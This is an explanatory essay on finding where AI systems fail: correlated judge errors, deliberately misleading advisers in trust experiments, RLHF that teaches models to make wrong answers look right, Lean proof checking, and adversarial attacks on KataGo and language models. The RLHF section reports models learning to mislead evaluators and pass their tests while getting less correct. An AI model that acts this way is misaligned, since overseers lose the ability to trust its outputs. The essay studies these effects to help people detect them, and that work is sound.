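Agreement is a much better sign that an answer is right when there are many ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model produce 12 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The model's most common answer was right on 11 problems. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different families was right on 17, the most that any choice among those solutions could achieve. The four models never all agreed on a wrong answer to these problems, because their mistakes led to different numbers. All four agreed on a wrong answer for 3% of multiple-choice graduate science questions, and for 14% of questions in a test with up to ten options.

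Chen's results are compatible with these, though they seem to show the opposite. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of them, all the models failed on the same ten. Without options, no model can guess correctly by luck, so all of them are more likely to fail. But they can give different wrong answers, and the user can then tell from the disagreement that something is wrong.

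A yes-or-no question about a contract has only one wrong answer, so two systems that are both wrong always agree. A firm could instead ask for the last day the client may give notice. Systems that miscalculated would probably give different dates, but systems that both used the original clause would still give the same wrong date.

### What diverse judges and a few checks can recover

Less accurate judges can still add information if their mistakes differ from those of the other judges. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the accuracy of a majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three best models alone reached 93.3%.

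Simply choosing models from different families helps less. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read verdicts on true and false claims from models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it rose slightly. The reason is that two judges with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of r are both wrong with probability

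p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Reducing the correlation leaves the first term unchanged, so two inaccurate judges will often be wrong together even if their errors are independent.

Imperfect diversity could still reveal a failure region. Suppose a firm buys a second contract system that is exactly as accurate as the first on both kinds of contract. Within each kind, the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.4, about the average that Kohli found. Out of 10,000 contracts, the firm could expect:

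| | Amended contracts | Other contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |
| First system's errors | 60 | 20 |
| Errors that the second system shares | 35 | 8 |
| Contracts on which the systems disagree | 50 | 24 |

The systems disagree on only 74 contracts, and checking those would uncover about 37 of the first system's 80 errors. With the lawyer who was right 90% of the time, finding 72 of the errors would have meant checking 1,064 disagreements. Amended contracts make up about two-thirds of the 74 disagreements but only 2% of all contracts, so this concentration would be visible before anyone looked up the right answers. A second system of similar accuracy can therefore be more useful than a much less accurate person for finding where an AI system fails.

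This would still leave 43 errors that both systems share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using about 100 trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and identify shared mistakes, but a random sample of 100 contracts would include only about two amended ones. Once the disagreements have drawn attention to amendments, the firm can instead audit amended contracts on which the systems agree. About 23% of the agreed answers on these contracts are wrong, so the chance of finding no errors in 20 of them is below 1%.

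It is harder to know which claims to check when disagreement between models gives no clue. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models had both accepted and trained a program to rank them by how likely they were to be false, again using the models' internal activity. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the tenth ranked most likely to be false were in fact false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. The program did much worse on kinds of data it had not seen in training, where a firm would most need the help.

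The firm also needs someone whose errors differ from those of both systems, such as outside counsel with the whole file. A lawyer who has the same incomplete file, or who finds the same wrong answer persuasive, would only repeat the error.

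## Errors that look like correct outputs

Whether an error can be detected depends on who is looking, how long they have and what tools they use. A lawyer whose file lacks an amendment cannot see that the system's answer is wrong, but outside counsel with the whole file can.

Rare errors can be easy to detect, such as those of a supermarket till, and a system could get 40% of cases wrong in ways its user will never see. An observer may also miss an error they could have detected. To distinguish undetectable errors from missed ones, someone could give the observer a batch of outputs, say that half are wrong, and allow the usual time and tools. If the observer sorts right outputs from wrong ones no better than chance, the errors are undetectable for that observer. If the observer sorts them well but misses the same errors in everyday work, the errors are detectable but go unnoticed.

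By this test, the cancers that radiologists missed during routine screening in Evans and colleagues' study were unnoticed, because at least one reader found each of them when half the cases in the set showed cancer. Most of the Swiss interval cancers were undetectable on the mammogram, because radiologists saw nothing abnormal even when they looked again.

### Why watching may never be enough

Suppose a publisher who reads no Hungarian has bought one of two translation systems without knowing which. Both translate news articles perfectly. One also translates recipes perfectly, but the other gets a quantity wrong in 30% of them, for example writing 200 grams of flour where the original has 300. The faulty system's English is just as fluent, and its wrong quantities are as plausible as the right ones. How many translations would the publisher have to read to find out which system they bought?

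No number would be enough. Bayes' theorem says that each translation multiplies the odds that the system is faulty by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that translation from the faulty system divided by the probability of seeing it from the sound one. If the two systems' translations look alike in every way the publisher can perceive, the ratio is always 1. After n translations,

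odds that the system is faulty = original odds × 1ⁿ = original odds.

The rule of three is no help, because it assumes that people recognise an error when they see one.

The argument depends on the ratio being exactly 1. Suppose a quantity looks odd to the publisher in 10% of correctly translated recipes and 20% of incorrectly translated ones. The faulty system would produce odd-looking quantities in 13% of recipes. A publisher who knew that 10% was normal would need about 650 recipes, on average, to get 20-to-1 evidence that the system was faulty. But to know that 10% is normal, the publisher must already have some translations it knows are correct.

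Outputs that look alike to one observer may look different to another. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a model's grant abstracts fooled biomedical experts 44% of the time but fooled five AI judges at most 4% of the time. The paper suggests that the AI judges may notice subtle differences that people miss, though it did not test this. The experts might learn to see those differences from abstracts labelled real or generated. To do the same, the publisher would need translations labelled right or wrong, and it lacks that ground truth.

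The argument also assumes that the publisher never learns what happens when people use the recipes. In practice, someone will eventually bake the cake, and readers may complain. Complaints would help the publisher tell the two systems apart, because one system would lead to more of them than the other, but they would be weak evidence, since cakes fail for many reasons.

The publisher cannot learn by watching whether it has the faulty system, but it could find out quickly with a better tool. If the system were the faulty one and the publisher asked a Hungarian speaker to check ten recipes, the speaker would have a 97% chance of finding an error.

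### An adviser that is always wrong

People who aren't shown the correct answers are in much the same position as the publisher. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people in this position can still learn which AI assistants to trust. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the first two experiments they got 49% right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

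In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations it was always right for one group and always wrong for another, and the first two experiments also had a group for which it was right half the time. It agreed with every participant on two of these four questions, so participants could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with them, and the researchers measured how often people switched to its answer.

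The first experiment had 123 participants, who saw the correct answer after each conversation. The last conversation was about a question they felt unsure of. People switched 95% of the time if the assistant had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 people went through the same procedure without seeing the correct answers. They switched 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, respectively, so the assistant's record made little difference.

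The third experiment, with 420 participants, assigned people at random to see the correct answers or not. It also made the last conversation a harder test for the assistant. Each participant discussed the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Every switch was therefore a mistake:

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Switched, after seeing correct answers | Switched, without seeing them |
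|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Other participants saw a one-line hint, supposedly from an AI, instead of having a conversation. Hints persuaded far fewer people, but the pattern was similar. Among participants who had seen the answers, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Among those who had not seen the answers, the figures were 19% and 16%.

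Feedback protected people from the bad assistant but made them more vulnerable to a mistake by the good one. After four conversations in which the good assistant was right, two-thirds of the people who had been told it was right each time let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't been told. With about 50 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap this large. A lawyer who gets prompt feedback on ordinary contracts could similarly become more willing to accept a wrong answer on an amended one.

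In the fourth experiment, American adults recruited online saw the correct answers and talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% in the same two conditions, a difference that was not statistically significant. When GPT-5 disagreed with people in the first conversation, before it had a track record, 83% switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it only when they see evidence of errors.

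### When false claims are less convincing

The assistants were somewhat less persuasive when they argued for false answers. Across the four experiments, in conversations where the truth of an AI's claim was unrelated to its record, people switched to true answers 81% of the time and to false ones 71% of the time, so they were reacting to some difference between the true and false outputs.

The difference mostly helped people who were already confident. Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. But people often consult an AI about things they are unsure of. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

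Conversation seems to have helped expose falsehoods, because true one-line hints were no more persuasive than false ones. Some false claims are hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9. When the assistant had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations.

However, people who resisted false claims did not go on to distrust the assistant that made them. In the third experiment's earlier conversations, people who received no feedback switched to the assistant's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was true, but only 48% when it was false. If a person's reactions are independent, they are therefore about seven times as likely to remain unconvinced in two disagreements with the assistant that is always wrong as with the one that is always right. Remaining unconvinced twice is useful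 evidence that the assistant is unreliable, but people still followed both assistants about equally often in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

The series was only five conversations long, and those in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students who earned nothing extra for accuracy. With easier questions or more at stake, people might learn more without feedback. The assistant was also deliberately persuasive, whereas an ordinary system's mistakes are usually accidental. But an assistant that is wrong every time should be much easier to identify than one that fails on 30% of one kind of case.

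### Training a model to look right

Ordinary training could also produce convincing errors without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to score well. Raters mark down only the errors they can see, so training doesn't discourage errors that look right.

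Suppose a model gets 20% of answers wrong and raters can spot half of these errors. If training eliminates every error they can spot and leaves the rest, the error rate falls to 10%, but anyone who checks the model with the raters' methods will find none of the remaining errors. Training might even add new errors if raters prefer a confident argument for a wrong answer to a hesitant argument for the right one.

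Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

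| What the model was trained on | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models became hardly any more accurate. For programs, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points and the evaluators' error rate rose by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort does not explain their errors.

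After training, the first model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The second model's wrong programs became harder to read but passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of a full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's. But the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests, while the untrained model's failed the first one.

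The programming result is about a proxy for human approval. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Its correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

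Evaluators also had only three minutes to check answers about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and they misjudged more than 40% of answers even before the training. With an hour, they might have caught many more errors. However, models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

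Studies from 2026 have found similar effects when AI judges replace human raters. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a model trained against a judge that had no answer key. The model's errors became more convincing, but checking its answers against the key showed that they became no more accurate. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of these wrong answers. Training the model against the panel did not help.

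Training may also turn a judge's weakness into a failure region in the trained model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compares training with an AI judge to training with an answer key and finds that a slight tendency in the judge can become a firm rule in the model. For example, if all the judges on a panel treat a certain kind of answer as doubtful, the model may refuse to give it.

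There is less new evidence about people. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* trained a model against a judge that was also learning to recognise generated text. This raised the share of abstracts that fooled biomedical experts from 44% to 55%, so training against an AI judge can also make outputs more convincing to human experts. But the experts were judging whether an abstract was real, not whether it was correct, and the abstracts may have become more convincing partly because they had improved. Wen and colleagues' study remains the more direct evidence that training can hide errors from people, though its models are now old.

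### How a proof checker exposes hidden errors

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A wrong sign can look normal until a reader redoes the calculation, and few people would redo every calculation in 722 manuscripts.

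About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the three withdrawn ones did not.

Lean checks formal proofs. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the standard definition, which goes back to David Hilbert: a formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, if the list contains "A" and "if A then B", then "B" can be added. A computer can check every line this way. If a sign error makes a line invalid, the checker rejects it, however convincing the argument looks to a human reader.

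Until recently, writing formal proofs took too long for most research. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. AI made this much faster in 2026, when Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers. Mathematicians can now find many errors that were practically undetectable a few years ago.

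The checker can have errors too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small core program that checks each step. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they released a fix an hour after the bug was reported to them. Mathematicians can also run a proof through a separate checker. The release notes for Lean (2026) mention one that did not have the same bug, but warn that a proof could exploit different bugs in both.

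Even a perfect checker shows only that the proof is valid for the statement written in code. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But the coded statement is about natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, and it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

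Someone would discover this mistake when trying to prove the statement, because no valid proof exists. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous. If the code accidentally required n to be both above 3 and below 2, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and a careless reader might think Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

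A formal proof may also be correct but cover only part of a paper. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result.

Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, but it can still take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. A subtle mistake in those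 definitions could go undetected even though a computer had checked every step of the proof.

A tool for contracts would have a similar limit. It might confirm that an answer follows from every document in the file, but someone would still have to ask the client whether the file was complete.

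## Searching for failure regions and teaching them to people

A user who waits for the contract system to fail on amended contracts will encounter about one such error every three months, and then has to recognise it. A tester can instead take 20 ordinary contracts, add an amendment to each that changes the termination clause, and ask the system about them. The tester knows the right answers because they wrote the amendments. If the system gets 30% of amended contracts wrong, the chance of at least one error in this test is more than 99.9%. With 20 contracts picked at random, the chance of at least one error on an amended contract is only 11%.

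Testing each contract with and without its amendment would also help identify the cause. Both versions have the same client, age and scan quality, so none of these can explain the difference if the system keeps answering correctly without the amendment and wrongly with it.

The test cannot show how often users will encounter the problem. The tester could find six errors in 20 test contracts whether 2% or 20% of the firm's contracts have amendments, but the firm would see ten times as many of these errors if the share were 20%. The tester's amendments might also be harder to read than real ones. A clerk could estimate the share of contracts with amendments by looking through a few hundred real files, without checking any of the system's answers. Finding out whether the tester's amendments are harder would take an audit of real amended contracts.

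Somebody also has to suspect that amendments cause errors before writing such a test. If nobody suspects a particular weakness, a program can search for weaknesses by trial and error, as researchers have done with the board game Go.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, is much stronger than the best human players. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then plays those moves out several steps ahead. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

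In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random moves. It played copies of KataGo that did not learn from their losses, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. It could find out what KataGo's network would do in any position but could not see the numbers inside the network.

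The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a fixed rule and repeated the training. The second adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, and then to capture it. It won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, at which KataGo is far stronger than any person. With 10 million steps, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

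The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gave no useful warning, since it stayed above 99% for most of a typical game, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring of stones.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that rings are very rare in the games the network learned from, so it evaluates them using patterns that work for ordinary groups. One such pattern uses the corners around an enclosed space to determine whether that space protects a group from capture, and it fails when the group loops back on itself.

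People could exploit the weakness once they had seen it. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used rings to beat several other leading programs. KataGo had been public for years and many professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

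For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game by playing cautiously and avoiding fights. The expert who knew about rings gave KataGo a nine-stone head start and still won. They played different versions of KataGo under different conditions, but the contrast gives some idea of how much knowing about a failure region can help.

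How much the weakness matters depends on who chooses the positions. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games will seldom have a ring on the board, but an opponent who wants to win can produce one in almost every game.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never won. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps, using a slightly different ring.

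Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

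| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
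| KataGo after nine rounds | The same separately trained adversary | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences forced attackers to use more computing power, and one attacker rarely won once its opponent searched further ahead. Defending against any single fixed attack also took little computing power. But each defended program lost to a new attacker, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring.

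People see only minor differences between the rings in these attacks and find them all about equally easy to handle. "Be careful when KataGo has a large group in a ring" would have been good advice about every version in the table, although it doesn't cover the gift attack. A description that people can understand may therefore stay useful through several updates meant to make it obsolete.

Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but nobody knows how to make such networks fully reliable on rings. Ring sizes, enclosed spaces and neighbouring groups combine in too many ways for training to include them all. Wu adds that people often grasp the idea from a few examples.

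Researchers now also train attackers to find failures in language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker and several defending models at the same time, so the attacker has to keep finding new weaknesses. Defenders trained this way improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. The improvement extended to held-out tests, which is more encouraging than the results in Go. But KataGo's defences also looked good until researchers trained a new attacker against the finished program, so any defence should have to withstand an attacker trained in this way.

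This kind of search needs an automatic way to recognise failures. In Go, the rules determine who has won. A program could search for weaknesses in the contract system by generating contracts and amendments for which the correct answers are known. If it had to rely on a judge that accepts the system's wrong answers as correct, it would miss those errors however many cases it tried.

### Storms missing from the training data

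Gaps in a system's training data can suggest where to look for failures before anyone has seen an error. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by deliberately creating a gap. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI model that learns to forecast weather from past records. One version learned from all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another from the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. They tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

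The two versions were about equally accurate for the world's weather as a whole, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Comparing only their overall accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

A gap in the training data does not always produce a failure region. Other versions of the model were trained on strong cyclones from everywhere except the North Atlantic, or everywhere except the western Pacific. They still forecast Category 5 storms in the excluded region with some skill, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. Likewise, if the vendor of the contract system disclosed that its training data included few amended contracts, a buyer would have good reason to test the system on some, but could not be sure of finding errors.

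### Grouping errors and describing the groups

Programs can also find failure regions in cases that people have already checked. Many convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases get similar lists. They then look for clusters that contain many errors, and a language model describes what the cases in each cluster have in common.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a method for finding regions where people use an AI badly, either by following it when they would do better alone or by ignoring it when it would have helped. The method therefore needs data on people's decisions as well as the AI's. It defines each region as everything within a certain distance of a central point in embedding space, and searches for the regions where changing people's habit of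 following or ignoring the AI would prevent the most errors.

To describe a region, IntegrAI gives a language model 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. To improve the description, IntegrAI looks for the case outside the region that fits the description best and the case inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples and has the model write a new description, repeating the process for several rounds.

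In one example, the region consisted of images of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways and night but not the absence of cars, because the image captions mentioned cars only when they were present. After the method found an image of a busy city street at night, the next description included the lack of traffic. Similarly, if the contract summaries given to the language model leave out amendments, its first descriptions will too.

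Mozannar and colleagues also simulated an AI and a person with known strengths and weaknesses to test whether IntegrAI could find the right regions. They scored how well the regions it found matched the true ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. IntegrAI scored 0.41 on exam questions but only 0.06 on road images and 0.08 on everyday photographs. None of the three other methods tested scored higher on any of these, though one tied with it on everyday photographs.

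### Which regions are worth teaching

A program that groups errors usually finds more regions than anyone can remember. Stringham and colleagues' two measures help people choose among them. Coverage is the share of all errors that fit a region's description, and error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones among the cases that fit it.

Different descriptions of the contract system's errors can score very differently. Suppose that 20% of all contracts are more than ten years old, including 80% of the amended ones, and that the system gets 30 of the 40 contracts amended by letter wrong:

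| Description | Contracts | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts | 10,000 | 80 | 100% | 0.008 |
| More than ten years old | 2,000 | 52 | 65% | 0.03 |
| Amended | 200 | 60 | 75% | 0.43 |
| Amended by letter | 40 | 30 | 38% | 3.0 |

A warning about old contracts is clearly worse than one about amended contracts, since it covers fewer errors and raises far more false alarms. Choosing between a warning about all amended contracts and one about only those amended by letter is harder. A user who checks only contracts amended by letter finds an error in three out of four, but misses 50 of the 80 errors. Checking every amended contract finds twice as many errors but takes five times as much work.

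Stringham and colleagues checked whether language models have regions worth teaching. They took 4,900 school mathematics problems that already had labels for 49 skills, and looked for skills where the model got at least one problem in three wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which covered 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%. Users of GPT-4o would have less to learn, but the lesson would not cover the other 89% of its errors.

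They then hid the labels and tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover the patterns in the mathematics problems and in two sets of exam questions. A language model rated how well the best-matching description fitted each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings agreed closely with a person's.

| Method | Lowest and highest average rating |
|---|---|
| Show a language model all the wrong cases | 2.9–4.5 |
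| Ask it to contrast wrong cases with right ones | 2.4–3.4 |
| IntegrAI | 2.4–3.1 |
| Group wrong cases with a map of the embeddings | 1.7–4.5 |

Descriptions rated 4 usually had enough detail to be useful, while those rated 3 often left out something important. The simplest method did best overall, but no method was reliable across every model and set of questions. The ratings measure only whether a method found the known patterns, so a method that found all of them and added 20 false ones would score as well as one that added none. Users of the first method would waste time on the false patterns and might start ignoring its findings.

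### Two attempts at teaching

Mozannar and colleagues gave people lessons on ten regions in a task of spotting traffic lights in blurred road images. Each lesson began with one image. People gave an answer, with the AI's answer available, and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the region the image came from, saw how well people and the AI did there, and could look through more examples. At the end, people repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

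Afterwards, people judged 20 images with the AI's help. There were about 50 people in each group:

| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% |
| Person with AI, after lessons with no descriptions | 80.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with a recommendation on each image | 79.9% |
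| Person with AI, no lessons but a recommendation on each image | 81.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 5.2), the only statistically significant improvement over having the AI without lessons. This suggests that people can learn where to rely on a system, and that the two together can do better than either alone. It is less clear whether the descriptions were responsible, because the lessons without descriptions also used regions from a different method, and the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of lesson could easily be due to chance.

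The same approach did not help with multiple-choice exam questions. People who had GPT-3.5-turbo's answers got 75.0% right without lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues point to GPT-3.5-turbo's convincing explanations and to the wide gap in ability, since it got 72.9% right alone and people got only 52.8%. Some of the descriptions were also poor. For example, one lesson was to ignore the AI on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which is too broad to help most people decide whether to use its answer to the next question.

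Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam experiment with the same descriptions but a different measure. Before and after the lessons, 20 people recorded whether they would use the AI for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen of the people became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). People without a graduate-level background in computer science improved the most.

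The results varied widely by subject. Accuracy at predicting the AI's failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions did not really fit. On questions that matched none of the descriptions, accuracy rose from zero to 63%, so people did not simply start applying the descriptions to every question. The figures for single subjects are rough because there were only 20 questions per person.

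Every participant received the lessons, so some of the overall improvement might have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends, so ordinary users may learn less. Stringham and colleagues had first tried recruiting strangers online, but trusted only two of the six in a pilot to have understood the task.

### Measuring what people have learned

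The results of the two experiments on exam questions can both be correct, because a person can know that a system will probably fail without knowing the right answer. Skill at predicting failures is the more useful thing to measure when the user can ask someone else, and the joint accuracy of person and AI is more useful when the user has to answer alone.

Scoring people's predictions as right or wrong works poorly when the system usually succeeds even inside its failure region. Suppose a test has ten amended contracts and ten ordinary ones, and the system makes only three errors, all on amended contracts. A lawyer who trusts every answer predicts 17 of the 20 results correctly. A lawyer who has been taught that the system fails on amended contracts, and so distrusts it on all ten, predicts only 13 correctly, so the teaching would appear to have made that lawyer worse.

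Asking for probabilities solves this. For each contract, a tester can subtract the stated chance of an error from 1 if the system was wrong or from 0 if it was right, then square the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. On these ten amended contracts, a lawyer who says 30% each time scores 0.21, while one who knows only the overall error rate and says 0.8% scores 0.30. The first lawyer scores better by knowing that the system often fails on amended contracts, without having to predict each failure.

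### Teaching when errors are very rare

Suppose the vendor makes the contract system ten times more accurate on every kind of contract. It now gets 3% of amended contracts wrong and 0.02% of the others. Amended contracts still cover 75% of the errors, and an error is still 150 times as likely on them. But the error ratio has fallen from 0.43 to 0.03, and a lawyer who checks every amended contract now finds one error in about 33 contracts, instead of one in every three or four.

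A set of 5,000 contracts with known answers would include about four errors, three of them on amended contracts. That is too few to pick out amendments from a long list of possible causes, so somebody would have to suspect amendments or write test cases.

A lawyer who learned the lesson would also rarely see it confirmed. With one amended contract a month, the next error would be nearly three years away, and people tend to forget limitations they never encounter. Stringham and colleagues' participants finished within 75 minutes, so their experiment does not address this problem. A firm could remind its lawyers regularly, or have a program send every amended contract to a second lawyer so that nobody has to remember. On-screen reminders may not work. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, showing people a recommendation with each exam question, without any lessons, lowered their accuracy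 from 75.0% to 69.8%, although chance could explain the drop.

When a vendor updates an AI system, what people have learned about its failures can become outdated. Finding failure regions again with IntegrAI requires new data on both people and the AI, and the vendor may release another version before a firm has collected it. Retesting a known region is quicker, since a firm could write 20 new amended contracts after each update and check whether the system still fails on them. The contracts should be new because the vendor may have trained the system on the old ones, and it could then pass those but still fail on similar ones. KataGo, for example, learned to handle the exact attacks it had practised against but still lost to slight variations.

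### Practice where no answer key exists

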